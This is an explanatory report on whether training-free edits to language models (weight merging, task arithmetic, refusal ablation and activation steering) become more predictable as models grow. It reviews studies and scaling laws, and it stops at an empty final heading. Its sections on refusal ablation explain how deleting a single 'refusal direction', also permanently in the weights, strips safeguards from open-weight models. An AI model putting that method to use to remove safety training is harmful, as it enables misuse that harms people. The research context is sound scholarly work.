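# Whether Training-Free Edits to Language Models Stay Predictable as Models Grow More Capable

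## What are training-free edits, and what would make one predictable?

A training-free edit changes a trained language model by direct arithmetic on its numbers, with no further training at the time of the edit. In the four common kinds, an editor averages the model with related models, adds or subtracts the difference between two versions of it, deletes a single direction from its internal computation, or pushes that computation a fixed distance along a chosen direction. Each takes minutes. People use these edits to combine skills, to make models less toxic or more truthful, and to remove safeguards. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are free to download. It therefore matters in practice whether such edits become more reliable or more brittle as models get larger, newer and more capable.

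### What there is to edit

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and turns the final vector into a probability for each possible next token. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what each layer does to its input. Training sets them, and they then stay the same whatever a user types. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a text, so they change with every prompt. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the open-weight Meta model that Braun studied in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), has about seven billion weights and 32 layers, and it passes 4,096 activations per token from one layer to the next.

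A layer does not overwrite the vector that reaches it. It computes a correction and adds it on:

x (next layer) = x + attention output + MLP output

The attention part draws on earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token's vector separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a vector that an editor adds at one point reaches all the later layers.

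Developers train a model in stages. The first and longest stage teaches it to predict the next token across a huge body of text and produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as writing code or holding a conversation. The fine-tuned weights have the same shape as the base model's, so anyone who has both sets can subtract one from the other. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a chat model to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's other behavior, not in a separate filter, so an edit to those weights can change it.

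### The four edits

Merging combines several models that share a base model. Write θ for the complete list of a model's weights. The simplest merge of n models is their average, weight by weight:

θ′ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

Merging entered wide use in 2022, when *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) averaged models that had been fine-tuned from the same starting point with different settings. The models were 72 versions of CLIP, which links images and text, all tuned to label the photographs in the ImageNet test. The best single version scored 80.38%, and the plain average of all 72 scored 79.97%. An average that added each version only if accuracy on held-out pictures did not fall scored 81.03%, and it took no more computation to run than one model. Merging has since become ordinary practice. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) mentions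 its use in building Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) calls it a mainstream component of model development. Developers usually merge experts, which are copies of the base model that have each been fine-tuned on one task. Song and Zheng consider the shared base the most important condition for success.

A task vector is what fine-tuning changed. If θ₀ is the base model and θ₁ the fine-tuned one, then

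τ = θ₁ − θ₀, and the edit is θ′ = θ + λτ

where λ sets the strength. A positive λ adds the task and a negative one subtracts it. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the method and gave a neat example of subtraction. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic internet comments until 57% of its output was toxic, took the task vector, and subtracted it from the original model. Toxic output fell from the original 4.8% to 0.8%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size did nothing. Making the vector took training, of course; the subtraction took none, and that is the sense in which the edit is training-free.

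Averaging is a special case of the same arithmetic. Scaling the sum of n experts' task vectors by λ = 1/n and adding it to the base gives the plain average of the experts' weights, because the base cancels out.

Refusal ablation removes one direction from the residual stream. Picture the stream as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and let r be an arrow of length one that points from where harmless requests typically land towards where harmful ones do. Ablation subtracts the part of the stream that lies along r, which mathematicians call a projection:

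x′ = x − (r · x) r

In two dimensions, if x is (3, 4) and r points straight up, the projection removes the upward part and leaves (3, 0). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this idea to refusal in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction whose removal stopped it from refusing most harmful requests, with little effect on its other abilities. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga. Applying the same projection to the weights that write into the stream gives identical behaviour, so the change can be permanent. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a distinct direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, with the safety-related ones lying closer together, and some components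 of refusal remain after ablation.

Activation steering adds a vector to the stream and leaves the weights alone. The usual recipe takes two sets of prompts, one that shows a behaviour and one that shows its opposite, and subtracts the mean activations:

v = mean(a⁺) − mean(a⁻), and the edit is x′ = x + m v

Here m is the strength, and the strength and layer together make up the operating point. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) popularised the method with a single pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate". The unedited model continued the opening "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Later versions average over hundreds of pairs, which gives a less noisy estimate of the direction.

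### Why steering belongs with the weight edits

Steering looks like the odd one out, since it touches activations. The difference is smaller than it seems. Most of the arithmetic inside a layer has the form Wh + b: the layer multiplies its input h by a matrix of weights W and adds a bias b, a fixed vector that is itself part of the weights. Now add a steering vector at every token and regroup:

(Wh + b) + m v = Wh + (b + m v)

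The right-hand side is an unsteered layer with a different bias. (For a layer without a bias, b = 0.) Saving the steering vector into the model's weights as part of the bias therefore gives the same outputs as adding it while the model runs. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), an early steering paper about truthfulness, describes this and came with a stand-alone Llama 2 model whose biases already included the steering vector.

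The regrouping works only if the same vector is added at every token. Turner and colleagues added theirs at only some positions, which a constant bias cannot reproduce. Steering is also a narrow kind of weight edit. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the methods. A change to the matrix W shifts the activations by an amount that depends on the input, while a steering vector shifts them by the same amount for every input. For a layer as wide as those in Llama 2-7B-Chat, the vector has 4,096 numbers, and a square matrix of the same width has nearly 17 million.

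*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits of the similarity between steering and weight updates, using a broader form of steering that is trained and can vary with the input. For small changes, the two have almost the same effect on a layer, and the difference shrinks with the square of the change. For larger changes, their effects can differ more. A layer outputs its input plus a correction, and an update to the layer's last weight matrix can alter only the correction. Steering after the layer acts on the sum and cannot treat the two parts separately. So a finding about steering is evidence about weight edits in general, but not proof, and the evidence weakens as the changes get larger.

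### Five tests of predictability

An edit can be predictable in one respect but not in another, and readers usually can't see this when a study reports only one number. Five tests cover most of what someone relying on an edit would want to know.

The size of the average effect comes first because nearly every paper reports it. Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL towards the topic of weddings, and at the best layer over 90% of its completions used wedding-related words, against about 2% without steering. A large average is a good sign, but the effect can still vary widely between prompts. An edit that raises the score on every prompt by ten points has the same average effect as one that raises it by thirty on half the prompts and lowers it by ten on the rest.

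That is why this report looks at spread, both across inputs and across repeated runs. Braun chose 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about model behaviour because earlier work had found that steering worked reliably on some of them and poorly on others, and that it shifted the answers to some individual questions in the opposite direction from the one intended. In merging, the spread comes partly from which experts are combined, so Yadav and colleagues repeated each merge with three random draws of experts.

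Side effects are whatever else the edit changes. Ilharco and colleagues measured them with control tasks, which are tests whose results the edit should not change. They also compared the task vector with gradient ascent, a form of training that pushes a model away from the unwanted text. Gradient ascent did better at reducing toxic output, which fell to zero, but it ruined the model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion, compared with 16.9 for the task vector. Xu and colleagues also separate the intended effect of steering from its side effects, scoring a model's leaning towards the target concept apart from its ability to write something coherent and on task. In the two models they tested, stronger steering raised the leaning until it levelled off, while the ability to write usable text was best near zero strength and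 declined from there.

The fourth test is whether settings carry over to another model. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by trying values on held-out data. *Inference-Time Intervention* offers no theoretical argument for the best strength and leaves the user to find it by trial and error. Xu and colleagues steered one model at layer 20 and another, of similar size, at layer 14. If each new model needs a fresh search, the edit may work on all of them and still be unpredictable in the sense that matters to an engineer, because nothing learned on one model reduces the effort or risk of editing the next.

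The hardest kind of prediction is forecasting an edit's result before making it. Braun found two signs that a steering vector will work, both visible in the activations used to make it. The individual differences between paired prompts point in similar directions, and the two groups of activations separate cleanly along the vector. For merging, Song and Zheng still list predicting which models will merge well as an open theoretical problem. The selective average in *Model soups* avoids the problem by testing the effect of each model after adding it, which is sensible but doesn't forecast the result. Xu and colleagues fit curves closely to their steering results, which shows that the response to steering strength is orderly, but fitting existing measurements achieves less than predicting the result for a model nobody has edited yet.

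### Scale, generation and capability

"As models grow" can refer to an increase in scale (the number of parameters), generation (the release date within a model family), or capability (what the model can do). These often rise together, so they are easy to confuse.

Within one generation, capability rises with scale. Alibaba released four small Qwen3.5 models in early 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) gives their scores on a general intelligence index: 9 for the model with 0.8 billion parameters, 16 for 2 billion, 27 for 4 billion and 32 for 9 billion. Across generations, a smaller model can outperform a larger one. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized model from the same series, outperforms the older Qwen3-235B-A22B with about a seventh of the parameters, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini*. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) found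 in *Densing Law of LLMs* that, across 29 open base models, the best capability available per parameter doubled roughly every 3.3 months. In one of their examples, a model with 2.4 billion parameters matched a 7-billion-parameter model released four months earlier.

Capability covers several abilities, which need not improve together. Xiao and colleagues measured it with five benchmarks that lean towards reasoning, mathematics and code. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, instead tested recall of obscure facts, such as the founding year of a little-known institution. Among 100 open models with known release dates, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero; the Densing Law would imply 1.29. Li argues that better training can pack a skill into fewer weights, whereas an arbitrary fact takes up a certain amount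 of storage regardless of training. Li presents this as a falsification of the Densing Law, which seems too strong because the two papers test different abilities. Still, the result means that a newer model of the same size can be much better at reasoning and no better at recalling facts.

A model's scale can mean its total number of parameters or the number that are active, meaning used for any one token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which the two numbers differ. (These experts are parts of a single model, unrelated to the experts in a merge.) Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active. In Li's data, the total is a better predictor than the active count of how many facts such a model knows, but it may not be the better predictor of how a model responds to an edit.

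Suppose refusal ablation works less well on a 30-billion-parameter model from 2026 than on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. The cause could be the extra parameters, a new style of refusal training, or greater capability, and we can't separate these causes with this comparison. Comparing sizes within one generation holds the date fixed, but capability still varies. Comparing generations at one size holds the parameter count fixed, but nearly everything else can change, including the training data. A trend with size, release date or capability can therefore vanish or reverse when models are compared on another of the three.

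Few studies are designed to separate the effect of model size from the effect of a better base model. Yadav and colleagues come closer than most. They used PaLM-2 at four sizes, from 1 to 64 billion parameters, and made every expert twice, once from the plain base model and once from a version further trained to follow instructions, which is better at new tasks with the same number of parameters. They then ran 384 merging experiments across these combinations, so each effect can be measured with the other factor held fixed.

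## Why does simple arithmetic on a network work, and why might size matter?

Adding two changes to a neural network's weights often adds their effects, and the standard explanation is that the changes are small. The network's design doesn't guarantee this result. A network is a long chain of multiplications with nonlinear functions in between, so changing one weight alters the effect of many others.

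### Small edits add up

Almost any smooth curve looks straight from close by, and a model's output behaves the same way as its weights change. Let f(θ) be one number that the model produces, such as the score it gives a particular next token. For a change τ to the base weights θ₀, the Taylor expansion is

f(θ₀ + τ) = f(θ₀) + g·τ + ½ τᵀHτ + …

The gradient g holds the rate at which the output changes with each weight, and the Hessian H holds the rates at which those rates change. The term g·τ is first-order, so doubling the edit doubles it. The term with H is second-order, so doubling the edit quadruples it. Two edits applied together give

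f(θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B) = f(θ₀) + g·τ_A + g·τ_B + ½ τ_AᵀHτ_A + ½ τ_BᵀHτ_B + τ_AᵀHτ_B + …

Every term written here except the last depends on at most one edit, so an engineer could measure it by testing the edits separately. The last term, called the cross term, exists only when both edits are present and is what researchers usually mean by interference.

In a toy model whose output is a × b, with both weights starting at 1, adding 0.1 to either weight alone raises the output to 1.1. Adding the two changes gives a prediction of 1.2 for both edits together, but the true output is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. The missing 0.01 is the cross term, which is the interference between the edits. If each weight increases by 1 instead, either edit alone gives 2, the prediction for both is 3, and the true output is 4. Making the edits ten times larger has made the interference a hundred times larger, raising it from 5%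 to 50% of the predicted change.

The same arithmetic shows why editors care about the strength λ. Halving the strength of both edits halves their first-order effects but quarters the cross term. (This matters when averaging many experts, where λ is 1/n.)

However, merging can harm a model even when the effects of the edits add perfectly. For example, if a coding edit by itself makes a model slightly worse at arithmetic, and its effects add perfectly to those of an arithmetic edit, the merged model will be worse at arithmetic than the arithmetic expert. *AdaRank* (2025), which proposes a way to prune task vectors for merging, applied the expansion to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The first-order term accounted for most of the change, so a straight-line approximation already captures much of the harm in those merges.

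### Weight disentanglement

What an editor wants from two task vectors is that each leaves the other's task alone. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, named this property weight disentanglement. For two tasks, it requires

f(x; θ₀ + α_A τ_A + α_B τ_B) = f(x; θ₀ + α_A τ_A) for every input x from task A

and the same with A and B swapped. (Here α is the strength of each vector.) On inputs from neither task, the edited model should behave like the base model. If the tasks are recognising cars and reading house numbers, adding the car vector should leave every house-number answer as it was.

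The disentanglement error measures how far a model is from perfect disentanglement. It is the share of A's inputs on which the answer changes when τ_B is added to τ_A, plus the share of B's inputs on which the answer changes when τ_A is added to τ_B. If those shares are 3% and 5%, the error is 0.08. The measure counts changed answers rather than wrong ones, so a model can be perfectly disentangled and still bad at both tasks.

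Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that higher-order terms improved accuracy when task vectors were added, contrary to a common guess at the time that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that only the first-order term matters. They tested three versions of CLIP, the image model that Wortsman and colleagues had averaged. They fine-tuned each version on eight image tasks and added all eight task vectors to the base. Then they put the same vectors into a linearised model, which keeps only f(θ₀) + g·τ. With ViT-B/32, one of the two smaller versions, average accuracy was 71.4% in the ordinary network and 57.1% in the linearised one.

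Linearised models did keep tasks apart better, so the team fine-tuned them directly. This produced task vectors suited to linearised models, and the resulting merged models outperformed ordinary merged models.

| CLIP version | Ordinary: accuracy after adding eight vectors (share of the experts' accuracy kept) | Linearised: the same | Gap in share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 71.4% (76.5%) | 76.5% (85.4%) | 8.9 points |
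| ViT-B/16 | 75.5% (80.0%) | 81.3% (86.0%) | 6.0 points |
| ViT-L/14 | 85.1% (88.8%) | 88.5% (93.5%) | 4.7 points |

The gap gets smaller further down the table. The low-error region also grew with model size on a map of disentanglement error for one pair of tasks, texture recognition and scene recognition. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues say this is plausibly because a model with more parameters needs to change each one less to fit the same examples, so it stays closer to the straight-line approximation.

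This is the main early evidence that weight edits become more predictable with size, but it is limited. In these model names, the letter stands for the size of the network (base or large) and the number for the width in pixels of the patches it cuts images into. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have nearly the same number of parameters, so the comparison includes only one real increase in size. The gap in plain accuracy also does not shrink steadily, going from 5.1 to 5.8 to 3.4 points. For language, the paper tested only one model, the small T5-Base, which showed a clear low-error region.

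The role of pre-training is clearer. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 from random weights, single-task accuracy averaged 48.5%, and adding the eight task vectors lowered it to 5.5%, about the level of guessing. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard, 2024) then found disentanglement in image models with several other kinds of pre-training, and again it strengthened with size. But the best strengths for these edits were only between 0 and 0.15, and adding task vectors gained just two or three points over training only a new final layer for each task, so a merged model can score well mostly because its base was already good.

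### What later work has corrected

Disentanglement describes a good result but doesn't explain it. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose that it arises because the base model uses separate internal features for separate tasks. They prove that if the model does this and the first-order approximation holds, disentanglement follows and the weight vectors serving different tasks are perpendicular. In a pre-trained CLIP ViT-B/16, they found that the angles between weight vectors cluster tightly around 90°.

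That last observation is weak support, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. In 768 dimensions, the width of that model, two random directions usually lie within two or three degrees of a right angle. This is also a modest reason to expect wider models to be easier to edit, since unrelated changes overlap less by chance. This reasoning doesn't extend to related tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks often share features, and in those cases their guarantee fails. Coding and mathematics experts probably share many features.

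The more serious correction comes from *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), which measured the cross term directly in merged language models. Zhu ran each prompt through four versions: the base, the base with edit A, the base with edit B, and the merge. At every layer, the cross term is the merge minus both single edits, plus the base. (In the toy example, 1.21 − 1.1 − 1.1 + 1 = 0.01.) Zhu then removed the whole cross term while running merges that had collapsed, meaning that they had lost much of their ability at a task. This left the coding score unchanged in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and recovered at most 4% of the lost performance in one with 7 billion.

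In these merges, interference accompanied the failure but did not cause it. The damage came from the sum of the two edits' separate displacements, which was roughly what a linear forecast would predict. This fits the finding in *AdaRank* and is somewhat encouraging for prediction, because an engineer could in principle foresee such a collapse by summing the experts' activations before building the merge. Zhu's evidence covers three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and one lightweight kind of fine-tuning, so larger edits may still fail in the way the older account describes.

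### Behaviours as directions

Steering and refusal ablation rest on a different assumption. They add or delete a single direction, which assumes that the behaviour lies along it. The general form of this assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of their input, such as sentiment or truthfulness, as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that two new papers used the phrase in 2022 and 447 did in 2025, often with different meanings.

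The strong version is that all features are linear, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. Lee and colleagues list several. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and other models place numbers on a spiral. On a circle, the effect of adding a fixed arrow depends on the starting point. If the seven days are evenly spaced, adding the arrow from Monday to Tuesday moves Monday forward by one day. But Friday is on the far side of the circle, where the same arrow points backwards, so adding it there lands nearest to Thursday. Braun judges the strong version almost certainly false, but notes that many features respond steadily to a push along one direction over a useful range.

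The weak version of the claim, that some features are linear, is true but nearly useless, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues argue that a claim becomes testable only when it specifies one model, one layer, one feature and one set of data. It must also state whether the feature is only present in linear form or whether the model uses it. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, can show that a feature is present, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it. Even if a probe detects harmful prompts with 99% accuracy, deleting its direction may not change any of the model's answers. Evidence against the claim would be a probe that fails at the stated layer, or an edit along the direction that fails to change the output as expected.

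The result can depend on which feature researchers look for. In a small model that plays the board game Othello, probes trained to identify pieces as black or white were 62 to 75% accurate, while probes trained to identify them as "my" pieces or "your" pieces were 99% accurate.

Evidence for a direction in one model does not carry over to a model with different training data or a different architecture, so each new generation of models needs its own evidence. Some theory suggests that linear features will keep appearing. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows in a simplified model that next-token prediction and gradient descent together favour them. Lee and colleagues point out that this theory covers only the last layer, whereas steering tends to work best in the middle layers, and nobody has explained the mismatch.

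Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) provide some direct evidence on width in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*. They trained linear probes on models of several sizes and families to distinguish prompts about pleasant events from prompts about unpleasant ones. The probes were clearly more accurate in models whose residual stream had more than about 2,000 dimensions. In plots of the final layer, the two groups of prompts separated cleanly only above about 3,000 dimensions. This is a reason to expect steering to become more predictable with size, but the wider models were also generally more capable, so width may not be the cause. And although a probe can show that a feature is present, it doesn't show that the model uses it.

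Small models are unlikely to be held back by a lack of room for features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features that can be linearly stored in and read from a layer can grow exponentially with its number of neurons. But when a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, so a push along one will slightly move others.

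### Why larger models might be harder to edit

Larger models usually have more layers, and each layer after an edit can distort it further. In Zhu's measurements, about 70% of the cross term leaving a layer came from the previous layer, and each late layer enlarged the cross term it received, by 8% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 14% in Llama-3.2-1B. When Zhu erased the cross term early in the network, later layers rebuilt it almost exactly. Erasing it near the output worked better.

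More layers need not mean more distortion in total, even if it compounds from layer to layer. The Qwen model has 28 layers and the Llama model 16, but if those rates hold across the second half of each, the total growth is about 2.9-fold in both. Two models from different families cannot establish a rule. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that deeper models distort edits more. Skipping a layer in the first half of a network changes later computation substantially, while skipping one in the second half has little influence on the layers after it. Researchers have measured how language models carry and amplify edits, but the claim that amplification worsens with depth is still conjecture.

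Later layers can also make up for something an editor removes. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) deleted one attention layer at a time and found that another would partly compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied the same effect, self-repair, in single attention heads, the units that work side by side within an attention layer. Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly to the score of the correct next word. Deleting it should lower the score by 0.5, so if the score falls by only 0.2, later components have supplied the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in all the model families and sizes they examined. It was incomplete, varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes overshot, and they doubted that it had a single mechanism.

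If that were the whole story, self-repair would be a serious obstacle to forecasting. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make it look much more orderly. They worked with four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal behind the verdict. Instead of deleting that signal outright, the team turned it down by degrees, through zero and into reverse, and recorded how components in later layers responded:

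contribution = own + γ × dose

A dose of 1 is the intact signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal reversed. The constant γ is specific to each component, and "own" is what the component contributes at zero dose. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative γ. Those 52 components are counterweights that oppose the signal even in the intact model. Their opposition shrinks in proportion to the signal, which is why removing the signal seemed to trigger an emergency repair.

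Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. The size of γ also correlated with a measure computed from the weights alone, before any intervention, so self-repair can be partly predicted in advance, at least for one simple task. The response levelled off beyond full reversal, so the linear fit failed there and may not hold for strong steering. Neither Ahmad and colleagues nor Rushing and Nanda show that compensation grows with model size. Refusal ablation may also be less affected by compensation than a single-layer edit, because it stops every layer from writing along the deleted direction, and any compensation would have to come from other directions.

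If a larger model spreads a behaviour over several directions, an edit to one of them will change the behaviour only partly. Researchers have studied this most for refusal. More generally, *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) reports that the number of linear dimensions a model uses to represent text grows in proportion to its width, while the number of independent ways in which those representations vary stays at about ten. This suggests that the representations lie on a simple but curved surface that winds through more dimensions in wider models. An edit that moves a representation in a straight line might leave such a surface sooner in a wider model, but this is speculation, and the measurement concerns text in general rather than any one behaviour.

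The problem is sharper in mixture-of-experts models, where a small component called a router scores the expert subnetworks for each token and sends the token to the top few. When the scores are close, an edit that slightly changes the residual stream can change which subnetworks are chosen. The Taylor expansion requires the output to change smoothly, so it fails at such a switch. This argument is mathematically sound, but how often edits cause switches is an open empirical question here, and Zhu and Ahmad and colleagues both worked with models that have no router.

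Finally, developers now put models through longer post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training, which could move the weights further from the base. In the toy example, weights that move ten times further produce cross terms a hundred times larger. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on how far the weights drift from the base. Under ordinary fine-tuning, this limit rises in proportion to training time. If the developer adds a penalty for drifting, the limit levels off, and the model stays closer to its first-order approximation. They also note that in earlier experiments, fine-tuning of language models was nearly linear in some cases and not in others.

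Both theory and experiments on language models therefore support the link between staying close to the base model and behaving linearly. It is conjecture that newer models have moved far enough from their base models to spoil weight arithmetic. If they have, this would mainly affect merging and task vectors, since a steering vector does not depend on the distance from the base.

It also works against the explanation that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues gave for their CLIP results. Extra parameters let each weight move less for a given task, but longer post-training moves each weight more. A larger model of the same generation could therefore be easier to merge, while a newer model of the same size could be harder to merge.

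## Does merging become easier as models grow?

Merging larger models usually gives better results, mostly because larger models are better to begin with. In a study of more than 10,000 merges, the gain from merging itself barely changed with model size. The choice of expert models and the amount of training each received can matter much more than the number of parameters.

### Four merging methods

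Suppose three experts changed the same weight by +0.5, −0.3 and +0.01. The four common methods combine these changes differently.

Averaging adds the mean change, 0.07. The two large changes mostly cancel, so the merged weight ends up far from its value in either of the experts that changed it most.

Task arithmetic adds the sum of the changes, 0.21, multiplied by the strength λ. With λ = 0.5, the weight rises by 0.105.

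TIES (short for trim, elect sign and merge) tries to prevent the cancelling. It first trims each task vector by setting its smallest changes to zero, on the assumption that they are mostly noise. This removes the 0.01 in the example. It then adds up the remaining changes to each weight and keeps the sign of the total, which is positive here because 0.5 outweighs 0.3. Finally, it averages only the changes that have this sign and multiplies the average by λ. Only the 0.5 is left to average here, so with λ = 1 the weight rises by the full 0.5.

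DARE (drop and rescale) thins each task vector before the merge. It sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the others by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, the change of +0.5 becomes either 0 or 1, so its expected value stays 0.5. The editor then merges the thinned vectors by task arithmetic or by TIES. The combination with TIES is called DARE-TIES.

### The PaLM-2 experiments

Yadav and colleagues trained each of their PaLM-2 experts on one of eight kinds of task, such as summarisation, sentiment analysis or answering questions from memory. They merged two, four, six or eight experts at a time and divided the merged model's score on each task by the score of that task's expert. A result of 1 means the merged model is as good as the expert. The results for merging all eight experts were as follows.

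| Base model | Method | 1B | 8B | 24B | 64B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Averaging | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Plain | Task arithmetic | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Plain | TIES | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Plain | Dare-TIES | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Instruction-tuned | Averaging | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Instruction-tuned | Task arithmetic | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
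| Instruction-tuned | TIES | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Instruction-tuned | Dare-TIES | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Every method did best at 64 billion parameters. Below that the trend was uneven, and only task arithmetic improved at every step. With two experts the rise was steadier, and averaging the instruction-tuned ones gave 0.85, 0.90, 0.94 and 0.97. Instruction tuning made a bigger difference than size. Merges from the instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter model kept more of their experts' performance than merges from the 64-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning. Yadav and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning improves weight disentanglement, but they did not measure it.

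The four methods also converged, all scoring 0.93 at 64 billion parameters with an instruction-tuned base. Yadav and colleagues suggest that large experts have so many spare parameters that the refinements in TIES and DARE stop mattering. Size alone was not enough, since TIES still trailed the others by 0.11 on the 64-billion-parameter base without instruction tuning.

On tasks that no expert had trained on, models merged from eight instruction-tuned experts with task arithmetic scored 1.05, 1.03, 1.18 and 1.09 times as high as the unmerged base, from the smallest size to the largest. Ordinary training on all eight kinds of task at once gave 1.11, 1.12, 1.18 and 1.05, so merging matched it at 24 billion parameters and exceeded it at 64 billion. With a base model without instruction tuning, merging remained well below ordinary training, at 1.35 against 1.72 for the largest model.

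The eight-expert scores rest on less evidence than the number of merges suggests. There are only eight kinds of task, so all three random draws pick the same set of eight experts. Google has never released PaLM-2's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment.

### A scaling law for merging

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, looked for a formula for how merging scales. They trained nine experts from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models at each of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with identical settings. Five experts covered branches of mathematics, three sciences and one code. They then built 10,866 merged models from different sets of experts, using averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE.

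They scored each merge by cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Lower scores are better. A cross-entropy of 0.739 corresponds to a typical probability of 48%, and 0.430 to 65%.

For a model with N parameters and k merged experts, the average loss over different sets of experts closely followed

E[L | N, k] = L∞(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

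The floor, L∞(N), is the loss that the curve approaches as the number of experts grows. The second term is the tail, which is the loss that further experts could still remove. The constant b is a small correction. Both the floor and the size of the tail depend on N through power laws:

L∞(N) = L* + B N^(−β) and A(N) = A₀ N^(−γ)

L* is the loss that would remain at any size, and the exponents β and γ determine how fast the floor and the tail fall as models grow.

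The formula accounts for between 97.5% and 99.7% of the variation in average loss across the nine domains and three of the methods. Wang and colleagues also fitted the curve to merges of one, two and four experts and predicted the results for up to nine with little error. This passes the hardest of the five tests of predictability, but only for the average of many merges at a model size someone has already tested.

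They also prove why the tail should shrink as 1/k. Treat each expert's task vector as an independent draw from a distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how widely the vectors spread in each direction. An equal-weight merge of k experts moves the base by

c × (mean of the k task vectors) = cμ + ε

where c is the overall strength and ε is the amount by which this particular set happens to differ from the mean. Averaging k independent draws divides their variance by k, so ε has covariance c²Σ/k. Now apply the Taylor expansion around the point θ₀ + cμ. The first-order term averages to zero, because ε does. The second-order term does not, because near a minimum the loss curves upwards and a departure in either direction raises it. Its average gives

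E[L] ≈ L∞ + A/k, with A = ½ c² Tr(HΣ)

The trace Tr(HΣ) multiplies the curvature H by the spread Σ, direction by direction, and adds up the results. Merging experts that differ only in flat directions barely raises the loss, whereas the same difference in a sharply curved direction raises it a lot.

For example, a model with one weight, a curvature of 2, a task-vector variance of 0.1 and c = 1 has A = ½ × 2 × 0.1 = 0.1. Its loss exceeds the floor by 0.1 with one expert, 0.02 with five and about 0.011 with nine. Merging an unlimited number of experts would reduce the loss by 0.1 compared with using one, so five experts achieve 80% of the possible reduction and nine achieve 89%. In general, k experts achieve a fraction 1 − 1/k of the possible reduction. This fraction does not depend on A, so it is the same for every model size.

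Wang and colleagues measured progress as a share of the gain from merging nine experts. The typical merge passed 85% with five experts and 90% with six. A pure 1/k tail would reach 90% with five, so the real gains came slightly later than the theory predicts.

The proof assumes equal weights, a shared base and a loss whose curvature changes smoothly. For TIES and DARE, it applies only to the task vectors left after trimming or dropping. It also holds model size fixed, so any evidence that A shrinks as models grow has to come from the measurements.

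### A better merge or a better base?

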